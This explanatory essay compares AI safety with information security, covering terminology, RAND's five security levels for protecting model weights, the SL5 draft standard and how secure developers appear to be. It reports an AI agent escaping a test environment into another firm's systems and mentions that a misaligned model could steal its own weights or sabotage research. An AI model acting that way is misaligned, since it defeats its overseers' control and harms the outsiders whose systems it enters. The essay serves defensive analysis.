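# Information Security and AI Safety: Which Overlaps Matter and Why They Receive Little Attention

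## What safety and security mean, and three senses of "AI security"

Information security means protecting information and computer systems from people who try to read, alter, disrupt, destroy or use them without permission. AI safety means keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm that no attacker intended. Information security is the much older field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the rise of AI safety to debates from the mid-2000s onwards about hypothetical machines more capable than people.

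AI safety and information security overlap wherever an attack on or by an AI system could do serious harm. Someone may steal a copy of a powerful model, tamper with a model's training data, or feed a finished product text that changes its behaviour. An AI program with legitimate access to a company's computers may misuse that access. Security engineers have long experience with similar problems, but their contact with AI safety researchers has been uneven, partly because of vocabulary. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, found that researchers disagree about what "safety" and "security" mean. Some treat security as part of safety, while others treat safety as part of security.

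### The working vocabulary

Lin and colleagues break a security problem down into an asset, which is something of value; an adversary, who wants to take, damage or misuse it; and a vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets the adversary do so. An AI company's assets include its models, its training data and the computers that hold them. The adversary may be a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a grudge.

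A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what resources the attacker has. Nobody can judge whether a system is secure without one, because a lock that stops a teenager will not stop an intelligence service. The research organisation RAND applies this principle to the protection of AI models, with five security levels that range from stopping amateur attackers to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The attack surface is every point at which an attacker can attempt something. A chatbot that only answers typed questions has a fairly small attack surface. If it can also read email and browse the web, anyone who can send it a message or publish a page gains a point of entry.

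Defenders traditionally pursue three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The EA Forum's *Information security*, a short reference entry, includes all three in its definition of the field. Confidentiality means that information is kept from people with no right to it. AI models threaten it in an unusual way because they memorise parts of their training data, and Qi and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered long passages of such data word for word from commercial chatbots. Integrity means that data and systems stay free of unauthorised changes. Slipping false examples into a training set violates the integrity of the data. An attacker can also violate the integrity of the system without touching the model's code or data, by making tiny alterations to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. Availability means that the system keeps working for the people entitled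 to use it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Other developers, including most of the companies that train the most capable models ("frontier developers"), need to guard their weights.

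Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is tasked with achieving a room free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The robot has literally fulfilled its objective. Because no attacker caused this failure, most writers classify alignment as part of safety.

### The adversary as the dividing line

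The usual distinction between safety and security is whether someone is trying to cause the harm. Older industries made this distinction long before AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assigns accidental exposure to radiation to nuclear safety, and the malicious use of nuclear and radioactive material to nuclear security. IAEA training slides list earthquakes, pipe breaks and operators' mistakes under safety, and theft and sabotage under security. They give the containment structure around a reactor as an example of something that serves both. In aviation, as Qi and colleagues describe it, safety covers technical standards and operating procedures, while security covers passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and police on board.

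This division has practical effects. American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because explaining how a site is guarded also reveals its weak points. Medical devices are perhaps the more instructive precedent for AI, because rules written with malfunctions in mind did not, by themselves, get manufacturers to think about attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress followed with legislation in 2022.

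Some languages use one word for both safety and security, such as Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues warn that negotiators who agree on "AI safety" may later discover that they agreed on different things.

A technical defence that catches accidental damage can fail against the same damage done deliberately, because an adversary who knows about the defence can work around it. Lin and colleagues explain this with a standard example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the number again and compares. If random noise has corrupted the message, the two numbers will almost always differ, so Bob detects the error. But Eve can alter the message on its way and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, a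 similar number that nobody can compute without a secret key that she shares with Bob.

Qi and colleagues put the same difference in mathematical form. If L(d, x) is the loss that a design d allows in a situation x, an engineer who worries about accidents looks for the design with the smallest average loss over the situations that arise in ordinary use. This is an ordinary problem of risk minimisation, and plenty of data helps to solve it. An engineer who worries about attackers instead looks for the design with the smallest maximum loss over every situation that an attacker could bring about, which is a game against an opponent who moves after seeing the defence.

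Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and has a flaw that appears by chance in one conversation in a million. It will fail about ten times a day, which barely affects its average performance, but an attacker who has found the flaw can trigger it every time. The flaw's past frequency is a poor guide to this risk, so security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single adaptive attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues think this habit can mislead when applied to safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may fail against a determined attacker and still prevent a lot of accidental harm, so they want evaluators to measure how well it works against each kind of threat separately.

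### Where misuse belongs

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether there is an adversary and by what needs protecting. On the second test, safety protects the surrounding world from the system, and security protects the system from outsiders. Both tests classify a burst pipe as a safety problem and a stolen fuel rod as a security problem. They give different results when a person deliberately uses an AI system to hurt someone else. The first test points to security because there is an adversary, but the second points to safety because the harm falls on the outside world and the system itself may be working properly.

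Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so deliberate exploitation falls under security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which describes practice at the chip company NVIDIA, also lists misuse under security. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, uses Lin and colleagues' definitions but arranges its chapters by shared defences. It groups security with privacy because encryption, access policies and monitoring serve both.

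The best-known international assessment instead counts malicious misuse as a safety problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also included malicious use in its three categories of risk, listing it first, followed by malfunctions and systemic risks to society.

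Lin and colleagues object that such a broad sense hides a difference in remedies, since accidents call for testing and better specification while attacks call for cryptography and adversarial modelling. They concede that the broad sense is useful in public debate and high-level policy. This seems right, because a minister who wants to know what harm AI could do has little reason to leave out deliberate harm. But an engineer choosing between a checksum and an authentication code needs to consider whether an attacker might tamper with the data.

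Other writers use neither test. Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, makes "AI security" the umbrella term, places alignment under it, and limits "AI safety" to preventing a model from saying harmful things. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security by scope. It defines safety as the absence of intolerable risk in the whole system, including its human users, and security as the enforcement of boundaries set by a policy's owner. By these definitions, most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish are about security, because they show that the company enforces its own limits but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

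How people define these terms can affect funding and law. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues fear a similar exclusion on a larger scale, in which academics campaign for "AI safety" rules assuming they cover security, but legislators read the phrase narrowly and leave attackers out of the final text.

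### Three things called "AI security"

People who work in the field encounter the phrase "AI security" in three senses, though it looks more precise than "AI safety". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that experts agree that it means protecting models from threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned data.

One sense of "AI security" is securing AI products. The assets are systems such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic model, and the people who rely on them. The adversary is any outsider who wants to make the system fail, deceive it, or extract confidential data from it. This work differs from ordinary cybersecurity because the weakness often lies in what the model has learned, rather than in a faulty line of code that a programmer can repair. If a model leaks something it memorised, the operator may have to retrain it, add restrictions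 around it, or accept the risk.

"AI security" can also mean using AI in cyber attack and defence. In this sense, the things to protect are ordinary software and networks, which may contain no AI, and the adversary is a person or group that uses AI to break into them. Attackers can use models to find software flaws to exploit, and defenders can use similar models to find and repair those flaws first.

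The remaining sense is securing AI developers. The assets are a frontier developer's weights, research secrets and computers. The adversaries people usually have in mind are foreign states, along with insiders and rival companies. The methods are largely those any organisation with valuable secrets would use. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a list of project ideas for advanced AI, deliberately returns to the classical definition of security as protecting information systems against unauthorised use.

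Success in one of these tasks does not necessarily help with another. A developer could protect its weights from every intelligence service and still have a chatbot that obeys instructions a stranger hid in a web page, while the weights of a chatbot that resists such instructions could be stored on a badly guarded server. It therefore matters which of the three a government or funder is paying for when it announces an investment in AI security.

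Policymakers have added a looser usage, in which "AI security" replaces "AI safety" altogether. The clearest example is Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the plans for the institute, and its glossary counted harms from AI as safety matters whether "deliberate or accidental". In that document, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack, including theft. On 14 February 2025, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all cases of people using AI to do harm, which the 2023 glossary would have put under safety. Security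 had come to mean protecting the country and its citizens from dangers from AI.

It is less clear how much changed apart from the name. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but also that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing. However, Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to Parliament ten days after the announcement, said that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. Risks from the models themselves are a safety concern, which a body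 with "security" in its name is now responsible for.

### Four cases

Lin and colleagues' standard example of a safety failure is a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because its training data was poor, and the other definitions mostly agree. If somebody had planted false medical claims in the training data, the same wrong answer would count as a security failure, and the developer would have to look for an intruder as well as for better data. The patient cannot see the cause, so somebody has to investigate before anyone can classify the failure.

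Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail, for example to get help with a crime. Lin and colleagues call it a security matter, while the *International AI Safety Report* counts the resulting harm under safety. Qi and colleagues classify the broken safeguard as a failure of the system's integrity, and therefore of security, and any injury to a victim as a safety matter. This distinction helps with an old dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics said that the bomb-making instructions produced by jailbroken models were too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues replied that the safeguard had still failed, and that more capable models would have more harmful information to reveal. Later events have supported this reply. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the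 models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Even so, the boundaries of this case are unclear. Some users provoke a model out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and it is hard to say whether they are adversaries. Other users are malicious and harm a victim, but they break no defence because the model simply complies. Whether a user broke a defence may matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States, a company that built no safeguards could be liable for the harm, whereas one that followed best practice might escape liability because the users who got round its safeguards had broken the causal chain.

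Of the four cases, a stolen model looks the easiest to classify. It is a security problem under every definition, since the weights are the asset, the thief is the adversary, and some vulnerability let the thief in. But the theft causes no immediate harm of the kind that safety researchers study, because the copy behaves exactly as the original did and nobody outside the company has suffered yet. That harm could come later, if the thief runs the model without the developer's restrictions or sells it to someone who will. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat poor cybersecurity as a "risk factor", a condition that makes harm more likely by making it easier for malicious people to obtain a system and misuse it. The case for treating theft as a safety problem depends on the threat of that later misuse.

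In the last case, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) breaks into a system on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into another firm's systems, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) distinguishes AI that misbehaves without any adversary, AI that attackers manipulate, and AI that attackers use as a tool. For OpenAI, the break-in was a safety failure, because its models misbehaved without an adversary. For the other firm, it was an ordinary intrusion, with exploited vulnerabilities and unauthorised access, except that the adversary was an AI that nobody had directed to attack.

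"Adversary" may be the wrong word for this agent. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He may well be right that there was no malice. But Eve is harder to stop than noise because she looks for a way past whatever Alice has put in place, for example by recomputing a checksum, and an agent bent on finishing its task can do the same. Once something is searching for the weak point, a one-in-a-million flaw can no longer be treated as rare, and the defender has to plan for the worst case whether the searcher is a spy or a program with a badly chosen goal. The adversary test still works in this case if "adversary" covers anything that searches in this way, but some alignment failures then become security problems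 too.

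## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing a set of weights that a thief could copy for almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that gave the field most of its vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Building such a model from scratch also requires the training data and the developer's training methods. A thief who has the finished weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

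Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft and cannot get the copy back. RAND cites press reports that a language model leaked from Meta in 2023 and another from the French company Mistral in 2024. It judges that at least one of these models, and arguably both, was among the best available at the time, and that nobody could undo the leaks.

A commercial model has to run on many machines at once to answer its users, so the developer can't keep its weights locked away. Most users reach the model over the internet, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. RAND considers five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

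The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason. Ideas for training models better are much harder to contain because, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They add that stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, while a stolen idea can improve every later model the thief trains, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. A company that protected its weights perfectly could therefore still lose ideas that a well-equipped rival would value more.

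None of this applies to open-weight models. RAND notes that once a developer has published the weights, securing particular copies is pointless.

### RAND's catalogue of attacks and attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including national security officials, senior staff from frontier AI companies, people from the wider security industry and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, it compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. RAND included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real system. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts said states had used them in secret.

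The vectors fall into nine categories. The largest is unauthorised physical access to systems, with seven vectors. Human intelligence (working through people) and attacks specific to AI have five each. Running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, and undermining the access control system have four each. Bypassing the main security system, gaining "nontrivial" access to data or networks, and attacking the supply chain have three each.

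Only five of the 38 attacks RAND lists are specific to AI, so weight theft is mostly a familiar security problem, even though the target is new. RAND left out attacks that are unlikely to help a thief, such as slipping false examples into training data. It also warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, encrypting the main copy of the weights does not prevent theft if a researcher has left an extra copy on a poorly guarded server.

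RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes, which the following table summarises.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
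| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few highest priorities |

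Insiders fit awkwardly into RAND's attacker categories because a disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, although the defensive measures only partly overlap.

A state can mount operations of more than one class. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a company has to judge how badly a state wants its model. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives the example of a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets. Protection against OC4 might be enough for that company. Ladish thinks it realistic to expect the top states to rank the leading AI companies much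 higher.

RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed using each vector. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only widely available protections. By these ratings, eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that thinks only about criminals could easily overlook these eight.

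The scores for the strongest attackers are also the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its estimates may be too low, which is plausible, but this secrecy also means that outsiders have to take much of the case for the highest levels on trust.

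### The five security levels

Each security level is the protection a system needs against the matching class of attacker, so SL3 should stop OC3. The levels are cumulative. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice. Employees need more than a password to reach sensitive systems, and they have only the access their jobs require. The company encrypts the weights as best it can, logs who opens them, keeps its software reasonably up to date, and reviews its security at least once a year. A company gets much of this by using a modern cloud provider.

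At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches for them. Staff who work with the weights must use physical security keys. An accredited outside firm tests the system before anyone calls it secure, and qualified people are on call around the clock. RAND says the main aim at this level is to apply basic security measures everywhere. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

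At SL3, even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights directly and must use software designed to make copying difficult. RAND suggests allowing no more than 20 people to make full copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, the company runs a programme against insider threats, and a highly skilled outside team attacks the system with inside knowledge of its design. The security team has at least two dozen members or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is more.

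SL4 requires the weights to be held in a physically separate installation, and the cables out of it can carry only a small amount of data. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of operations at the level of capable states. The team can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

For SL5, RAND recommends storing weights on a network with no connection to the outside world when they are not in production use. Under one storage option, no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network in a month, by any route. Everyone who enters must be supervised. Engineers verify key hardware components with mathematical proofs, and no one may connect an outside device to fix a production fault, even if the repair would otherwise take longer. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently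 not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The number of independent defences also increases, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed, and testers have to attack each one separately. A state may know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, so the defender has to assume some layers will fail without warning.

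RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's lists for the top two levels are a compromise between these views, and RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

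### How the main defences work

Reducing the number of copies comes first because every other measure has to cover each copy. Researchers tend to copy weights to whatever machine suits their work, and a security team cannot watch a copy it doesn't know about. Storing weights centrally in a few managed locations lets the team control access and notice unusual behaviour. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

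Better interfaces can ease this conflict. Chatbot customers don't need access to the weights, and neither does much research. RAND suggests that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could run through functions that accept data and return results without revealing the weights. Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a machine with a strict limit on its output, or work in a sealed room with no network. This would disrupt current habits, since much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals is designed for full access to the weights.

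Limiting outgoing data can make model weights harder to steal because they are so large. RAND gives the example of a server that stores the weights and lets authorised users upload code and data through an input-only connection. A second connection returns the output at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Approved researchers could receive a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, while some frontier models already take up 1 terabyte or more. Even if one or more researchers used their entire quotas to copy the weights, the theft would take long enough to be less feasible or less useful.

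RAND advises against setting the limit on outgoing data by file size alone, because a compressed or partial copy of the weights might still work well. It recommends assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. At SL4, the limit must be built into the hardware and cover every connection, so that the total data leaving in a year is no more than, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights.

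A physical limit works even if nobody notices the thief, but RAND's experts debated it heatedly. Supporters called it extremely useful and said it would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. RAND also concedes that the approach might no longer be workable if much smaller models gained the same dangerous abilities as large ones. Such a limit also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival buys a model's answers and trains on them.

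Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and anyone who controls the computer can then read it. With confidential computing, a sealed part of the hardware generates the key to the weights and never releases it. That part runs only code that auditors have approved and signed, and the code can output only the model's response. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was immature for AI chips and did not protect against someone with physical access to them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial products' protection still does not cover physical attacks.

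Even with technical limits, a company must still trust some people, so RAND also recommends vetting. At SL3, the company checks every employee's background, and every six months it extensively screens those with access to the weights. At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme modelled on the US government's programme for staff whose reliability is critical, if possible with support from counterintelligence agencies. Vetting makes it harder for a foreign service to place or recruit a spy, but no private employer can investigate people as thoroughly as a government can.

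Outside testing is needed because a security team may miss weaknesses in its own system. RAND's requirements for this testing become stricter with each level. At SL3, the outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so that it can test what an insider could do. At SL4, the team must also have a track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. The company itself tests whether the weights are isolated by running software alongside them that keeps trying to reach the internet.

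### The SL5 Standard

RAND described SL5 in general terms and left most of the engineering to others. A non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has taken it on. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given two months after the group was founded, that it had about 40 people. By the following March, its technical track alone had 100 participants, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and released more widely in May, is the most detailed public attempt to say what SL5 would require.

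Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. It contains 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. Each entry reprints NIST's text and adds what SL5 requires beyond it. Ten of the additions mainly call for applying existing federal guidance on supply chains, while others would force a developer to redesign its data centres. The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 requires, and later versions of the draft will add most of the controls that high-security systems already use.

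The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network for developing, training and internally using models, with no connection to any external network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that need direct access to the protected weights. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and run programs there as they go along. Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and a hardware limit caps how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they list this as an open question.

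The draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. The rooms have to follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive facilities, with continuous barriers on all sides, shielding against radio emissions, and double doors that control entry. A company cannot easily add these to a finished data centre. AI chips need to protect their memory from the host computer and resist tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production begins, so developers cannot wait until the chips go on sale to ask for them.

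The draft sets five levels of sensitivity for staff, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but they doubt it is enough. Companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

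Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research secrets and software as well as weights, and to stop attackers from copying, altering or disabling models. They mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage a model's value would come more from the research it does internally than from serving customers, so the company would lose less by keeping it on a network without internet access. They recognise that a misaligned model could try to steal its own weights or sabotage research, but leave measures specific to that threat to later versions.

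The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 now. In May 2025 Thiergart gave the goal as "within the coming three years", so the target has slipped slightly or at least become vaguer. The timing is uncomfortable because the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the effort, automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 on the default path.

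Several parts of the draft are unsettled. It does not yet set a figure for the limit on outgoing data. It relies on screening all incoming data for malicious content, though Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. It also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, though they ask in an appendix whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors, but according to the acknowledgements they do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

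### Proposals for government involvement

A company could not build all of SL5 alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to develop it over two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Nevo argues that public money is needed partly because companies bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises their systems.

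The programme has five parts, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services. Government agencies would audit the code that AI companies depend on, and fund tools to rewrite it or prove it correct. They would also release hardware-protection technologies that the government has so far kept to itself, and map where each component comes from. The staff part would develop ways to screen and protect employees. The shared services would include quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a hostile state might.

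The buildings would cost the most. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run trained models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model found after training to need more protection than its developer could offer. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships like those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 and leave the decision about whether to use it for later.

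The first of these steps now looks more practical than it did in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technologies. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This revises the view that SL5 was unachievable, but only for running models. The design still exists only on paper, and RAND recommends starting detailed engineering and prototypes next.

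Public standards are at an earlier stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from February, names highly capable states and sophisticated insiders as the attackers AI data centres have to expect. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda included the SL5 supplement, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. NIST then released a draft analysis of threats and gaps in AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft proposes basic security recommendations, which fall far short of a specification for SL5.

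### Where the developers stand

In February 2024, Ladish gave the best-known estimate of how secure AI companies actually were. His "informed guess" was that most leading companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, though he added that they probably varied quite a bit. That would make them fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and unprotected against even moderately funded state operations.

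Ladish, who made the estimate, had relevant experience, but he had left Anthropic in 2022 and based his remarks about the company on what he could see from outside. He described rapid improvement there, saying the security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen members two years later, with plans to double. He was much less optimistic about SL5. He guessed that it would cost around a third of an AI company's budget and, from his reading of RAND's interim report, thought it might take five years of research and development.

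Ladish supported his pessimism with cases from outside AI. Chinese state hackers obtained designs for the American F-35 fighter by starting with less secure contractors, and stole 22 million US government personnel records. These cases show what states can do to well-funded targets. His example of the hacking group Lapsus$ is more relevant to the gap between SL2 and SL3. In 2022 this loose group, which he described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, broke into Nvidia and took source code from Microsoft without advanced tools. Ladish said he expected states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, but he offered no direct evidence.

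In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks that require stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. RAND observed in 2024 that such frameworks did not yet include concrete security plans. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced stronger protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. If these protections work as described, they bring Anthropic close to SL3, at least against outsiders.

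Nevo was unimpressed by the other two companies' 2025 commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, which would leave those models exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. By Nevo's account, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these frameworks, so the criticism may not apply to later versions. DeepMind's commitment was also only a minimum, so its actual security could well have been better than SL2, while a company with an ambitious policy may fail to carry it out.

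Almost all of this evidence comes from companies' statements about themselves or the guesses of informed outsiders. RAND warns that it is difficult, and even controversial, to judge whether a real system meets a given level. Its benchmarks include no process for certifying a company, so a developer can claim to be at SL3 without any assessor agreeing. RAND recommends outside tests, but the company itself commissions them, and the recommended measures do not include publishing the results. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report on a company's weaknesses would help an attacker, but the public cannot tell a strong result from a weak one.

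The few independent judgements are cautious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who have their own scale for protecting research ideas, write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at its lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. Ladish's range therefore still seems a reasonable guess for the industry, with Anthropic probably near the top. The public evidence gives little reason to believe that any of the three companies could protect its weights from a state that made stealing them a priority.

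## Whether guarding the weights lowers the risk

Securing weights against a capable state would cost a developer a lot of money and slow its research, so the case for doing it depends on how much harm the security would prevent. In 2022, while he worked on Anthropic's security team, Ladish argued with Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI hardware and governance, that it could lower the risk of human extinction. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their argument needs five premises:

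1. Careless or hostile groups will try to steal advanced models.
2. Theft would give those groups something they could not soon get in another way.
3. A stolen copy runs without its developer's safeguards.
4. Theft intensifies the race between developers, which tempts them to take less care.
5. Developers can prevent theft at a bearable cost.

Ladish and Heim leave the premise about safeguards unstated, and worry mostly about careless groups using stolen work to build AGI themselves.

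They had good reasons to expect attempts at theft. AI could give states military advantages, the leading companies held valuable intellectual property, and officials could read the same arguments about the importance of AGI as everyone else. As a precedent, they cited Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. They allowed that spies might ignore AGI developers if governments thought AGI was too far off to be useful. That now seems unlikely. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in September 2026 that Washington increasingly treats frontier models as strategic assets (Feng, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*).

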